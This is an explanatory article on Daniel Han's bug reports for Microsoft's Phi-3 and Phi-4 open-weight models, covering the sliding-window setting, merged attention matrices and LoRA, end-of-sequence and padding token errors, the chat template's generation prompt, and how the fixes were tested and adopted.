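# Daniel Han's bug fixes for Microsoft's Phi-3 and Phi-4 models

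## The Phi models and the files that ship with their weights

Phi is a family of small language models that Microsoft has published since 2023. The models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run the trained parameters (the "weights", billions of numbers set during training). A download also contains a few smaller files, which software needs to feed text to the model and stop it at the right point. Daniel Han, co-founder of the software project Unsloth, reported faults in Microsoft's Phi-3 models in 2024 and in Phi-4 in January 2025. The Phi-4 faults were in the smaller files, not in the weights.

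Microsoft put Phi-4's weights on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, in January 2025. Users soon saw stray markers at the end of the model's answers, bits of internal formatting that should stay hidden. On 10 January, Han and his brother Michael published Unsloth's *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes* (2025), which announced four bugs and their fixes. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* that the post explained the odd suffixes he had seen in his own recent experiments with the model. Microsoft later merged changes based on Han's report into its own release.

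### Daniel Han and Unsloth

Han worked at the chip maker NVIDIA on faster machine-learning algorithms before he and his brother launched Unsloth in December 2023, according to *Daniel Han*, a profile by the conference organiser AI Engineer. Han is Unsloth's chief executive. Unsloth is open-source software for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples. It uses hand-written routines for graphics processors to save time and memory; for Phi-4, the brothers reported training at twice the speed with 70% less memory than a standard Hugging Face setup. The project now includes a code library, a web interface and a desktop application, and had about 75,000 stars on GitHub as of August 2026, according to a description accompanying the conference session *Compression at the Edge* (Alexiuk, Han and colleagues, 2026). Unsloth still supports new open models, and its *Fine-tuning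 Inkling 2 Mini Guide* covers a recent one from Thinking Machines Lab.

Han came to debug other companies' models because software like this has to reproduce them exactly. His first well-known case was Gemma, Google's open-weight family. Han compared the outputs of different implementations layer by layer and found that they disagreed, although they had loaded identical weights. One computed the GELU function exactly, while another used an approximation. Elsewhere, low-precision arithmetic rounded the positions of different tokens to the same value, so the model lost information about word order. His rule was to match the computation used in training, even if another formula looked better. During the workshop *Low Level Technicals of LLMs* (Han, 2024), an audience member said that their fine-tuned Gemma had risen on a leaderboard after the repairs, with no retraining. Han would not name a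 cause, since several repairs had been made at the same time. His founder's profile in Y Combinator's *Unsloth AI* gives his own count of more than 20 bugs across Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi.

### Phi-3 and Phi-4

Microsoft launched Phi-3 on 23 April 2024. The smallest version, Phi-3-mini, has 3.8 billion parameters, few enough to run on a phone. *Phi-3 Technical Report* (Abdin, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) reports that it scored 69% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many school and university subjects, and 8.38 out of 10 on MT-bench, a test of conversation. The report rates it level with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Two larger versions, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, scored 75% and 78% on MMLU. Microsoft attributed the results to the models' training data, a mixture of heavily filtered web pages and text written by other models.

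Phi-4 followed on 12 December 2024, the release date in Microsoft's *Phi-4 Model Card* (2024), some weeks before the weights reached Hugging Face. It has 14 billion parameters. Microsoft trained it for 21 days on 1,920 NVIDIA H100 processors and 9.8 trillion tokens, a token being a unit of text, such as a word piece, that the model reads and writes as a number. Abdin, Aneja and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, reported these scores, among others:

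| Test | Phi-3 (14B) | Phi-4 (14B) | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.9 | 84.8 | 81.8 | 88.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.2 | 56.1 | 40.9 | 50.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 44.6 | 80.4 | 73.0 | 74.6 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 57.9 | 63.0 | 80.0 | 84.8 |

A model small enough to run on one good graphics card outscored GPT-4o, OpenAI's much larger general model of the time, on science and mathematics. It was a good deal worse at following instructions precisely. These scores are from 2024, so they are weak evidence of what small models can do today.

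Phi-4's design differs little from Phi-3's, but it has a new tokenizer, the software and settings that turn text into tokens and back. The tokenizer's vocabulary has 100,352 places, some of them unused. Every special token has a new number in this vocabulary, so Microsoft could not reuse Phi-3's token settings unchanged.

Microsoft's *Phi open model family* page lists the family under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute the files. Han could therefore offer corrected copies without waiting for Microsoft.

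Microsoft has continued to add to the Phi family, most recently in March 2026 with a model that takes images as well as text (Microsoft, *Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision-15B*, 2026). In its own products, though, the company is moving away from Phi. *Microsoft Aion Instruct* (Al-Joundi, 2026) sets out a plan to replace Phi Silica, the 3.8-billion-parameter model built into Windows, with the new 2.3-billion-parameter Aion Instruct, with general availability targeted for late January 2027. The Edge browser switched from Phi-4-mini to Aion Instruct in November 2026 (Faisal, *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*, 2026).

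### What is in the download

The weights take up nearly all the space in a release like Phi-4's. They are useless by themselves, since a long list of numbers does not contain instructions for its own use. On Hugging Face the rest usually comes in this form:

| Part | Usual file | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model configuration | config.json | The shape of the network: how many layers, how wide, how far back each token can look |
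| Tokenizer | tokenizer.json and tokenizer_config.json | How text becomes numbers, and which tokens have special jobs |
| Chat template | Inside tokenizer_config.json, or a file of its own | How a list of messages becomes one string of text |
| Generation settings | generation_config.json | When to stop, and often how to choose each next token |

A mistake in one of these files often produces no error message. The model loads and answers questions, and the answers may be only slightly off.

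### From a question to a reply

In a worked example on Microsoft's model card, a developer supplies a list of two messages. The first has the role "system" and is an instruction to answer as a medieval knight who must explain things to modern people. The second has the role "user" and is a question about how to explain the Internet.

The model reads one unbroken sequence, so the chat template, a short script, has to join the list of messages into a single string. In Phi-4's format, each message consists of a marker that opens the turn, the name of the role, a separator, the text, and a marker that closes the turn. If the developer wants a reply, the template should then end the string with the generation prompt, which is an opening marker, the word "assistant" and a separator. A language model only continues text, and the most likely continuation after this ending is an answer from the assistant.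 Software turns the generation prompt on or off with a switch, because a complete conversation prepared for training already has its assistant turns, and an extra, empty one at the end would be wrong.

Next the tokenizer cuts the string into tokens and looks up the number of each. Ordinary words may become one token or several. Each marker should become exactly one, with a number of its own; if the tokenizer fails to recognise a marker, it chops it into brackets and letters, and the model receives something that it seldom or never met in training. The tokenizer settings also give three tokens special jobs:

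- The BOS (beginning-of-sequence) token opens the text in models whose training used one. Some software adds a second by accident, which can make a fine-tuned model worse.
- The EOS (end-of-sequence) token is the one at which generation stops.
- The padding token is filler. Software that processes several texts at once, in a batch, uses it to bring them to equal length.

The question is now a sequence of token numbers. The software has built an empty network from the model configuration and loaded the weights into it. Each token number selects a row from a table of learned values, and these rows pass through each layer in turn. The network then outputs a score for every entry in the vocabulary, which measures how well that entry would serve as the next token.

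How the software picks the next token depends on the generation settings and any developer overrides. At temperature 0 it always takes the highest-scoring token, while a higher temperature makes it more likely to pick lower-scoring tokens. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the sequence and runs the network again, so the knight's answer grows one token at a time. The model card's example allows at most 128 new tokens.

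The network cannot halt this loop itself. A chat model produces a token to mark the end of its answer, and the software running the model has to recognise that token and stop. The software compares each new token with the EOS token in the generation settings or, in some programs, in the tokenizer settings. Phi-4 ends its replies with the same marker that ends every other turn. If the EOS setting holds a different token, the software treats the marker as ordinary output and keeps generating, which is how formatting ends up on a user's screen. If the setting is right, the loop ends, and the tokenizer turns the numbers back into readable text with the markers removed.

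### Fine-tuning and local copies

Fine-tuning also uses these files. The training software formats each example conversation with the chat template, turns it into tokens, and pads the shorter examples in a batch with filler tokens. It then adjusts the model to make the correct next token more likely at each position, leaving out the padding because there is nothing to learn from it. The software usually recognises padding by token number alone, so if the padding token is also used for something else, those uses are left out of training too. The padding token therefore needs to have no other use.

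Few people can afford to adjust all 14 billion parameters. The usual cheaper method, LoRA, freezes the original weight matrices (the tables of numbers that make up each layer) and trains a small addition to each. The addition is "low-rank", meaning it is the product of two thin matrices that together hold far fewer numbers than the original. A matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns has 25 million entries. At rank 32, the setting in Unsloth's Phi-4 speed tests, the two thin matrices have 320,000 entries in total, about 1.3% as many.

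Many people who run models at home download a GGUF file instead of the original Hugging Face files. A GGUF file contains the weights, often at reduced numerical precision, together with the tokenizer data and usually the chat template. Whoever converts a model to GGUF copies its settings unchanged, so a wrong EOS token in Microsoft's files also appeared in GGUF copies made from them. A later correction by Microsoft could not fix copies that people had already downloaded. The Hans published corrected GGUF files along with their explanation.

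### How a lab could miss the faults

Phi-4 did well in Microsoft's tests even though the published files had errors, possibly because the tests never used those files the way the public did. Microsoft has not confirmed this, but its methods do not rule it out.

Abdin and colleagues tested the early version of Phi-4, before any chat training, with Microsoft's internal implementation of the benchmarks. On MMLU, this code used log-likelihoods, which measure how probable each possible answer is under the model. The model generated no text, so the EOS setting could not affect the result. The finished model had to write out its answers in simple-evals, a public test framework from OpenAI. Simple-evals extracts the final answer from each reply, so a stray marker after a correct answer would often not change the score. Research code may also keep its own list of stop tokens from the training period,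 in which case a wrong value in the public tokenizer settings would have had no effect.

The Phi-4 report contains a clear example of how much the surrounding software can matter. Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 66.3 on MATH in Microsoft's run, while Meta reported 77. Abdin and colleagues suspected the strict formatting rules of simple-evals, which Llama models have trouble following. Whatever the reason, the gap between the two scores is larger than the 7.4 points by which Phi-4 beat GPT-4o mini on the same test.

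## Phi-3 in 2024: the attention window and the merged matrices

On 23 April 2024, the day Microsoft released Phi-3, Han wrote a post questioning the size of the model's sliding window, which limits how many recent tokens each token can attend to. Phi-3-mini's configuration file set it to 2,047, and Han thought it should be 2,048. In June, in the talk *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama, & Phi 3*, he repeated the correction and told developers to split Phi-3's merged query, key and value matrices before fine-tuning with LoRA, which he said would otherwise not work that well.

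Han's point about the attention window concerns a single token, and whether he was right depends on the software that runs the model. His advice about the matrices is sound, but merging them was not an error.

### What the window limits

In each layer of the network, a list of numbers represents each token. In Phi-3-mini, the list has 3,072 numbers. The layer uses it to compute three new lists, called the query, the key and the value. In a process called attention, the layer compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, then averages their values, giving more weight to better matches. Without a limit, the token at position 4,000 would need 4,000 comparisons in every layer. A sliding window restricts the comparisons to the most recent tokens, which saves time and memory.

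The dispute concerns only the version of Phi-3-mini that handles up to 4,096 tokens. Another version handles up to 128,000. In *`sliding_window` is larger than `max_position_embeddings`*, a thread on Microsoft's model page, J22 asked why that version's sliding window was disabled. A Microsoft representative replied that the existing implementation of LongRoPE, the method that stretches the model's position encoding to long texts, did not support a sliding window.

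### 2,047 or 2,048

A sliding window of 2,047 looks like a mistake, since engineers usually choose powers of two for such sizes. In *Sliding window = 2047?*, Skyshine102 cited Han's post on Microsoft's model page and called the number weird for that reason.

However, Phi-3 was meant to run with FlashAttention, a widely used library of fast attention routines, which defines the window by its reach to the left and right of a token instead of its total size. The documentation, *flash-attn 2.8.3.post1*, gives the range for a token at position i as i − left to i + right, inclusive. A language model can't use later tokens, so only the left bound matters. A left bound of W therefore covers W previous tokens plus the current one, or W + 1 in total. For the token at position 3,000, a left bound of 2,047 gives positions 953 to 3,000, which is 2,048 tokens.

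Microsoft's model code for Phi-3, *Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct / modeling_phi3.py* (2024), passes the window setting from the configuration file straight to FlashAttention, where 2,047 produces a window of exactly 2,048 tokens. If Microsoft trained the model with a window of 2,048, as seems likely, its setting was correct for its own software, and raising it to 2,048 would have made the window one token too long.

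The code is inconsistent, though. Before it calls FlashAttention, it trims a copy of the stored keys and values and checks that 2,046 earlier tokens are left. The new token brings the total to 2,047, so here the setting includes the new token. For text without padding, the code never uses the trimmed copy, and the call to FlashAttention determines the window, but anyone who read only the trimming code would have concluded that Phi-3's window was one token short.

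Hugging Face has since changed how its general library handles the setting. In Hugging Face's *modeling flash attention utils* (2025), the software subtracts 1 before it calls FlashAttention, and a comment explains that the library usually defines a window by its total size. The same configuration file now gives a different window:

| Setting | Tokens attended to in Microsoft's 2024 code | Tokens attended to in Hugging Face's later code |
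|---|---|---|
| 2,047 | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| 2,048 | 2,049 | 2,048 |

So Han's number is right for software that treats the setting as a total. It was probably wrong for the usual software of 2024, including when that software ran Unsloth's own converted copy of Phi-3-mini. That copy set the value to 2,048 and used the model format of the French company Mistral. According to a comment in Microsoft's file, the function that calls FlashAttention came from the Mistral code in Hugging Face's library, so the converted copy would have attended to 2,049 tokens when run with that code.

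Microsoft made a similar mistake in ONNX Runtime, its program for running models on many kinds of hardware, which used to leave the current token out of the count. The onnxruntime commit *Fix Local Attention off by 1 bug* brought the program into line with Hugging Face's models. It warned that the mismatch could reduce accuracy but gave no measurements.

The effect on Phi-3 must be tiny. A text shorter than the window is unaffected. In a longer one, each token loses (or gains) only the most distant of about 2,048 neighbours. Information from that neighbour can still arrive indirectly, moving to a token in between in one layer and onward in the next, and Phi-3-mini has 32 layers. An error of one would matter more with a window of, say, 128. Han gave no measurement of the difference in his talk.

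### The chat template and the padding token

In January 2025, while answering questions about Phi-4, Han again said that Phi-3's attention window should be 2,048. He added that Phi-3 had "chat template issues" and pointed to a corrected copy of Phi-3.5-mini, a later model in the series. He did not say what was wrong with the template, so it is unclear whether it had the same fault he had just found in Phi-4's.

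In the 2024 talk, Han warned that Phi-3 used the same token for padding and for end of sequence (EOS), and its configuration file lists token 32000 for both. Training that ignores padding can then also ignore real EOS tokens, so a fine-tuned model may never learn to stop. Unsloth's software by then replaced the padding token automatically. Microsoft also used one token for both purposes in Phi-4, though a different one.

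### Why Phi's matrices are merged

The model computes a token's query, key and value by multiplying the token's list of numbers by weight matrices. Meta's Llama stores three separate matrices for this. In Phi-3, Microsoft stacked them into one tall matrix, and the software splits the result into three. Microsoft also merged the "gate" and "up" matrices in the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes every token separately. The software applies a fixed function to the gate matrix's output, then multiplies it by the up matrix's output. Hugging Face's documentation describes Phi-3 as very similar to Llama and lists the merging among the differences.

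Merging the matrices helps because a graphics processor does one large multiplication more efficiently than several small ones. It doesn't change what the model computes, because each row of a matrix produces one number of the output independently of the other rows. For the same reason, the merged matrix can be split between rows without changing any weights.

### What merging does to LoRA

LoRA is where the format starts to matter. It adds the product of its two thin matrices, B and A, to a frozen weight matrix W, so that the layer uses

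W + BA

in place of W. If W has m rows and n columns, A has r rows and n columns, and B has m rows and r columns, where r is the rank. Together they have r × (m + n) entries.

A combines the token's 3,072 numbers into r mixtures, and B turns those mixtures into changes to the output. If the query, key and value matrices are merged, they share one A, so at rank 32 the changes to all three outputs come from the same 32 mixtures, although each output has its own rows of B. Splitting the matrices gives each output its own A and its own 32 mixtures. The split version therefore has more room to adapt when fine-tuning must make the queries respond to one feature of the text and the values to another.

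It also has more parameters. In Phi-3-mini the query, key and value matrices are each 3,072 by 3,072, so the merged matrix has 9,216 rows. The counts for one layer are:

| Format and rank | Calculation | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Merged, rank 32 | 32 × (9,216 + 3,072) | 393,216 |
| Split, rank 32 | 3 × 32 × (3,072 + 3,072) | 589,824 |
| Merged, rank 48 | 48 × (9,216 + 3,072) | 589,824 |

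At equal rank, the split version trains 50% more parameters in this part of the model. The increase is about 16% for the gate and up matrices, which have 8,192 rows each. A comparison at equal rank therefore measures the combined effect of the separate A matrices and the larger adapter (the added trainable weights).

At rank 32, the split version can do everything the merged version can, because its three A matrices could be identical, but this no longer holds if the merged version gets rank 48 to make the sizes equal. The merged adapter can then make a more complicated change to the queries alone, using 48 mixtures instead of 32, while the split adapter can use up to 96 different mixtures across the three outputs. Which is better depends on the task, and only an experiment at equal size could show how much the splitting itself contributes. Someone who wants to keep Microsoft's format can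 also raise the rank, for which Han suggested values from 16 to 128 in his talk.

### Unsloth's evidence from May 2024

Unsloth had split the matrices a month before the talk. In Unsloth's *Phi-3 support, Llama 3 bug fixes, Mistral v0.3* (2024), the brothers explained that they had converted the mini and medium models to Mistral's format so that all of Unsloth's existing speed improvements would work on them. They reported training about 1.8 times as fast as a standard Hugging Face setup, with half the memory. The format also suited other software, and on the converted model's page Unsloth says it made the change so that the model could be used on many platforms. Mistral's format fit better than Llama's because it has a sliding window.

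The post offered two pieces of evidence that the conversion had worked. Members of Unsloth's community had submitted the converted Phi-3-mini to the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, where it was about as accurate as Microsoft's original. Other people's conversions to Llama's format seemed to do worse, especially on MMLU. The post's text gave no scores, but this is good evidence that Unsloth had not damaged the model, though not that it had improved it.

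The other result was a slightly lower training loss than with the original format, meaning the model predicted its training examples slightly better. Unsloth thought this was most likely due to 4-bit precision. To save memory, many people fine-tune a model whose frozen weights are rounded to 16 possible levels, with a scale factor that stretches the levels over the right range. Under Unsloth's explanation, three separate matrices can each have levels that suit their own weights.

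That would make sense if one scale factor covered a whole matrix, but QLoRA, the 4-bit method in Unsloth's speed tests, normally has a separate factor for every block of 64 weights. A row of 3,072 weights divides into exactly 48 blocks, so no block contains weights from two of the merged matrices, and cutting between rows should leave the rounding almost unchanged. The larger adapter is a simpler explanation, because more trainable parameters usually lower the training loss, whether or not the model does better on new text. Han gave a different reason in January 2025, attributing the benefit to the separate A matrices.

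### Converting Phi-4 to Llama's format

Phi-4 has merged matrices too, but Microsoft dropped the sliding window, so this time the Hans could convert the model to Llama's format. Unsloth announced the conversion with the Phi-4 bug fixes and said it made fine-tuning much more accurate, because LoRA could learn a separate A matrix for each weight matrix. The announcement included no experiment comparing the two formats at equal adapter size.

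Some readers were puzzled that a model could be moved to another company's architecture without retraining. Han replied that Phi-4's design was already close to Llama's apart from the merged matrices. The conversion consists of splitting those matrices, renaming the pieces to the names Llama software uses, and changing the configuration file to match.

Han checked the result in three ways. He compared the weights with torch.allclose, a function in the PyTorch machine-learning library that tests whether two sets of numbers agree within a small tolerance. He then ran random data through both versions and compared the activations, the numbers that the layers pass to one another, which he found "mostly similar bitwise". Exact agreement isn't expected, because a processor may add the same products in a different order when the matrices have a different shape, which slightly changes the rounding.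 Finally, he submitted the converted model to the Open LLM Leaderboard to compare its scores with the original's.

The checks on weights and activations are more informative, because small differences may not show up in a leaderboard score. They support the view that the two formats hold the same model, and therefore that Microsoft's merged version had nothing wrong with it. Splitting the matrices makes Phi easier to fine-tune and lets more software load it, but someone who only wants to chat with the model should get practically the same answers from either format.

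## Finding and repairing the Phi-4 faults

Han downloaded Phi-4 from Microsoft's page and ran it. In his first run he noticed two end markers in a row instead of one. In later runs he found a generation prompt, the opening of an assistant turn, at the end of a conversation even though he had switched it off. He then found the cause of both problems in the tokenizer settings, along with a third problem, a padding mistake he knew from other models. The code for the network itself was fine, unlike that of Google's Gemma 2.

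Unsloth announced four bugs, but the post describes only three, in the EOS token, the padding token and the chat template. Unsloth (2025) listed the same three in its software release notes. It is unclear what the fourth was.

Hugging Face keeps old versions of files, and Han cited the version he had examined, so anyone can compare it with the current one. This Python script prints the relevant settings for both:

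```python
from transformers import AutoTokenizer, GenerationConfig

name = "microsoft/phi-4"
old = "f957856cd926f9d681b14153374d755dd97e45ed"

for version in (old, "main"):
    tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name, revision=version)
    gen = GenerationConfig.from_pretrained(name, revision=version)
    print(tok.eos_token, tok.pad_token, gen.eos_token_id)

    chat = [{"role": "user", "content": "Name a colour."}]
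    off = tok.apply_chat_template(
        chat, tokenize=False, add_generation_prompt=False)
    on = tok.apply_chat_template(
        chat, tokenize=False, add_generation_prompt=True)
    print(off == on)
```

For the original files it should print `endoftext` twice, then the numbers 100257 and 100265, then `True`. For the corrected files it should print `im_end`, `dummy_85`, one or both of the same numbers, and `False`. (Phi-4 writes the token names inside angle brackets and vertical bars.)

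### The end-of-sequence token

Microsoft's original *special_tokens_map.json* used `endoftext` as the beginning-of-sequence, end-of-sequence (EOS) and padding token. In pretraining, a token like this usually separates one document from the next. Phi-4's chat format ends each turn with `im_end` instead, so Han changed the EOS token to that.

Suppose a user asks Phi-4 to name a colour, and the software stops only at `endoftext`:

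| Step | Token from the model | Is it `endoftext`? | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue | No | Adds it to the answer and continues |
| 2 | . | No | Adds it to the answer and continues |
| 3 | `im_end` | No | Adds it to the answer and continues |
| 4 | `endoftext` | Yes | Stops |

The answer ended at step 3, but the software could not detect this. Unless it removes special tokens before showing the text, the user sees "Blue." followed by both markers, the pair that Unsloth reported. A program that hides only the token at which it stopped would leave `im_end` on the screen, which is consistent with the suffixes Willison saw. At step 4 the model could instead have opened a new user turn, and it would then have written both sides of the conversation.

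Some programs avoided this problem. Hugging Face's standard generation function takes its stop tokens from the generation settings and ignores the tokenizer's EOS token, according to *eos and generate stopping*, a documentation page from the machine-learning project Forgather. If the settings list several stop tokens, any of them ends the reply. Microsoft's original *generation_config.json* listed both `endoftext` (100257) and `im_end` (100265), so this function should have stopped at step 3 even before Han's repair.

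The fault therefore mattered in programs that rely on the tokenizer's setting and in scripts that pass the tokenizer's EOS token to the generation function. GGUF copies were also at risk. Kenshiro-28's *The model doesn't report the ChatML EOS token* describes a similar problem with an earlier Microsoft model, in which a GGUF file specified the wrong EOS token. A reply blamed Microsoft's tokenizer settings.

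When Microsoft adopted Han's correction, it also shortened the list of end markers in *generation_config.json* to just `im_end`. This caused the opposite problem, because Phi-4 ends many of its short answers with `endoftext`. In a change proposed in 2026, Microsoft reported that after "The capital of France is Paris." the model gives `endoftext` a probability of 0.72 and `im_end` a probability of 0.27. The model is almost certain to end the answer there, but it is more likely to use the marker that the software no longer recognises. At temperature 0 it picks that marker every time, and the software keeps generating unrelated text until it reaches the token limit.

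| How the model ends its answer | Software stops only at `endoftext` | Software stops only at `im_end` | Software stops at either |
|---|---|---|---|
| With `im_end` | Runs on | Stops | Stops |
| With `endoftext` | Stops | Runs on | Stops |

Microsoft reproduced the run-on answers in old and new versions of both Hugging Face's library and vLLM, a program for serving models to many users. Generation stopped correctly once both tokens were back on the list of stop tokens. Microsoft's proposal, *Restore endoftext (100257) as a stop token in generation_config*, would restore the original pair and leave the tokenizer, template and padding corrections unchanged.

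Han's diagnosis still holds for the tokenizer, which can have only one EOS token. In his post, he did not ask for a shorter list of stop tokens in the generation settings. The *generation_config.json* in tjsw's copy of Phi-4, which is tagged "unsloth" and "llama", has the new padding token and both stop tokens, so Microsoft may have decided on its own to shorten the list.

You can test a setup by asking it a question with a very short answer and displaying the output with special tokens visible. There should be exactly one end token, at the very end. Sending one question at a time is best because the software pads the shorter replies in a batch, and with the original files this padding looks like a string of extra `endoftext` markers.

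### The padding token

The padding fault affects fine-tuning, which leaves padding out of the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Many training programs do this by labeling every padding token −100, which means "ignore". A real end token with the same number as the padding token gets that label too.

Take a training example in which the correct reply is "Blue." followed by `im_end`. Write p(x) for the probability that the model gives to token x at the position where it belongs. The loss on the reply should be

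−⅓ [log p(Blue) + log p(.) + log p(`im_end`)]

Training lowers this number by raising all three probabilities. If the software mistakes `im_end` for padding, the loss becomes

−½ [log p(Blue) + log p(.)]

and the example no longer teaches the model to end its answer after the full stop.

Whether this happens to Phi-4 depends on the combination of settings. In the following table, each example has two filler tokens at the end, and a dash marks a position that the software ignores:

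| Settings | Tokens | What the model learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Original files, chat format | Blue, full stop, `im_end`, `endoftext`, `endoftext` | Blue, full stop, `im_end`, –, – |
| Original files, plain text closed with the EOS token | Blue, full stop, `endoftext`, `endoftext`, `endoftext` | Blue, full stop, –, –, – |
| EOS corrected to `im_end`, padding set to the same token | Blue, full stop, `im_end`, `im_end`, `im_end` | Blue, full stop, –, –, – |
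| EOS corrected to `im_end`, padding set to `dummy_87` | Blue, full stop, `im_end`, `dummy_87`, `dummy_87` | Blue, full stop, `im_end`, –, – |

Unsloth's post says the fault arose because the padding and EOS tokens were the same, so training ignored both. That was true of the original files, but it did limited harm in the chat format, where the actual ending was `im_end`. This token had a different ID from the padding token, so the model still learned it. Problems could arise at the next stage, when software waited for `endoftext` instead.

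The fault was more serious for people who trained on plain text and, as is common, ended each example with the tokenizer's EOS token, because their models never learned to produce that token. The third row shows what happens when someone corrects the EOS fault but not the padding fault. Developers often set the padding token equal to the EOS token, and once the EOS token is corrected, this removes `im_end` from the loss, even at the end of ordinary chat replies. Han therefore had to correct both settings together.

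A model trained this way can still stop normally, because Phi-4 had already learned to end its turns before fine-tuning and a short run may not undo that. The write-up of Han's 2024 talk also notes that the problem depends on how the training software identifies padding. A program that records the length of each example and ignores only what comes after it can safely use the same token for padding and for ending a turn.

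Unlike Llama, Phi-4 has no token set aside for padding, so Han chose `dummy_87`, one of the unused tokens in its vocabulary. Microsoft's representative gugarosa explained in *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai* that Microsoft had rounded the vocabulary size up to a multiple of 64 (100,352 is 64 × 1,568) to make the model run faster, and had filled the extra places with "dummy" tokens. Microsoft did not use these tokens in pretraining or fine-tuning. Developers can rename them later and give them new uses, such as marking a request to look something up.

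The choice of `dummy_87` as the padding token was arbitrary, according to gugarosa, who guessed that Han had taken the last token in the vocabulary. Microsoft's later version of *special_tokens_map.json* uses `dummy_85` instead, which works equally well in Phi-4. The choice would have mattered in a later reasoning model, whose tokenizer config puts `dummy_85` at position 100349 and uses the last two positions for the markers around the model's reasoning. Padding with the last position, 100351, would have hidden the closing marker from training.

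Han left the beginning-of-sequence setting at `endoftext`, since Phi-4 does not use such a token. gugarosa also believed that Microsoft had not used one.

The script above shows whether the padding and EOS tokens differ, but some training programs change the padding token after loading it. A more reliable check is to print one batch of training labels and look at the end of each reply. The label there should be the end token's ID, which is 100265 in the chat format, not −100.

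### The chat template

Hugging Face's software controls the generation prompt with a switch called `add_generation_prompt`. Han found in the tokenizer settings that Microsoft's template added the prompt by default, so turning the switch off had no effect.

The original template probably attached the generation prompt to each user message. Microsoft had written the Phi-3-medium template that way, as the code posted in Orenguteng's *Correct chat template, system?* shows. That template added the assistant's opening marker after each user message, so an assistant message needed only its text and a closing marker. This works in the middle of a conversation, because a reply follows each user message, but it goes wrong at the end of the conversation.

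The table compares a template of this kind with Han's version, for a conversation that consists of the question "Name a colour." and, in the last two rows, the reply "Blue.":

| Conversation ends with | Switch | Original template | Corrected template |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | Off | Question, generation prompt | Question |
| The question | On | Question, generation prompt | Question, generation prompt |
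| The reply | Off | Question, complete reply | Question, complete reply |
| The reply | On | Question, complete reply | Question, complete reply, generation prompt |

Han was worried about the case in the first row. A serving library, software that runs a model for other programs, may format the messages with the switch off and then add the generation prompt itself. With the original template, the model would receive two generation prompts in a row, so a second assistant turn would open inside the first before any text. This pattern would have appeared rarely, if ever, in Phi-4's training data. Han did not measure how much it affected the answers.

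Ordinary chat software was less exposed to the template fault because it normally formats a question with the switch on. The widely used program llama.cpp, which runs GGUF files, does so in *test-chat-template.cpp*. With the switch on, both templates produce the same text, so the fault is unlikely to explain the stray markers that users saw.

Han's template formats every message as a complete turn, whatever its role. After the last message, a separate instruction adds the generation prompt if the switch is on. Elcaida's *phi4-2 / chat_template.jinja*, a file from a model trained with Unsloth, contains this version.

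The repair can cause problems for developers who relied on the old behaviour. The original template added the generation prompt even if their code never set the switch, but the corrected one does not. The model then receives a finished user turn with nothing to mark the start of the assistant's answer. Their code now needs to turn the switch on explicitly.

This fault had appeared in a model before Phi-4. In a 2024 GitHub issue, AndreiMuresanu's *add_generation_prompt=False in Tokenizer.apply_chat_template has no effect*, users reported the same symptom, and one solved it by replacing an early chat template with an updated one.

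Han pointed out that Microsoft's technical report shows the same format, and concluded that Microsoft had added the generation prompt by default during training. The report doesn't support so firm a conclusion. Its example conversation has two questions but only one reply, and ends with a generation prompt. A correct template would produce exactly this text with the switch on, because the second question has not been answered. The example does suggest how the mistake could have happened, since copying its format into a template without adding the switch would produce the behaviour Han found.

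A quick check is to compare the text with the switch on and off for a conversation that ends in a question, as the last lines of the script do. If the two are identical, the template does not use the switch. A second check is to add a reply to the conversation and print it with the switch off. The text should end with that reply's closing marker.

### The same kinds of fault in Phi-4-mini

Microsoft released Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model with a different tokenizer, in February 2025. Its chat turns close with a token named `end` instead of `im_end`. Unsloth uploaded its own versions within the month, including one at 4-bit precision. A copy of Unsloth's model card in MHKetbi's *Unsloth-Phi-4-mini-instruct* lists four corrections:

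- The padding and EOS tokens were the same, so Unsloth separated them.
- The chat template added an extra EOS token, which Unsloth removed.
- The EOS token was `endoftext`, and Unsloth changed it to `end`.
- The unknown token, which stands for text that the tokenizer cannot represent, was the same as the EOS token. Unsloth replaced it with �, the usual symbol for an unreadable character.

The padding and EOS corrections repeat those for Phi-4, but the template fault is different. For example, the template in ysdede's *Phi-4-mm-inst-asr-turkish-3 / chat_template.json*, from a fine-tuned version of the related Phi-4-multimodal, adds the generation prompt when that option is on. When the option is off, it adds the EOS token, even though the last message already has its own closing marker.

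If Phi-4-mini's template also appended the EOS token to finished training conversations, they originally ended with `end` and then `endoftext`. Changing the EOS token to `end` without editing the template would have made them end with `end` twice, and fine-tuning could then have taught the model to print it twice.

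## Testing the Phi-4 fixes and getting them into Microsoft's release

The Hans announced the Phi-4 fixes on 10 January 2025 and said the fixes greatly increased the model's accuracy, but the evidence for a large gain is weak. An independent test found almost no difference between Microsoft's files and Unsloth's, and the public scores the Hans cited mixed the effects of several changes. Microsoft still accepted the fixes after testing them for some weeks.

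### Unsloth's evidence

The Hans relied mainly on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face ran every submitted model through the same six tests. In its post about the fixes, Unsloth said its corrected and converted model did about as well as Microsoft's upload or better. In a shorter announcement, it said only that the fixed versions ranked "even higher" than Microsoft's.

The post also showed tests by two Reddit users. One ran a private multiple-choice test, on which the fixed version did much better. The other asked Phi-4 to draw a house out of text characters. One drawing from each version proves little, because the same model files can produce both a good house and a bad one when tokens are sampled partly at random. A reader mocked the use of Reddit comments as proof. Han agreed that they weren't a proper demonstration and pointed to the leaderboard instead.

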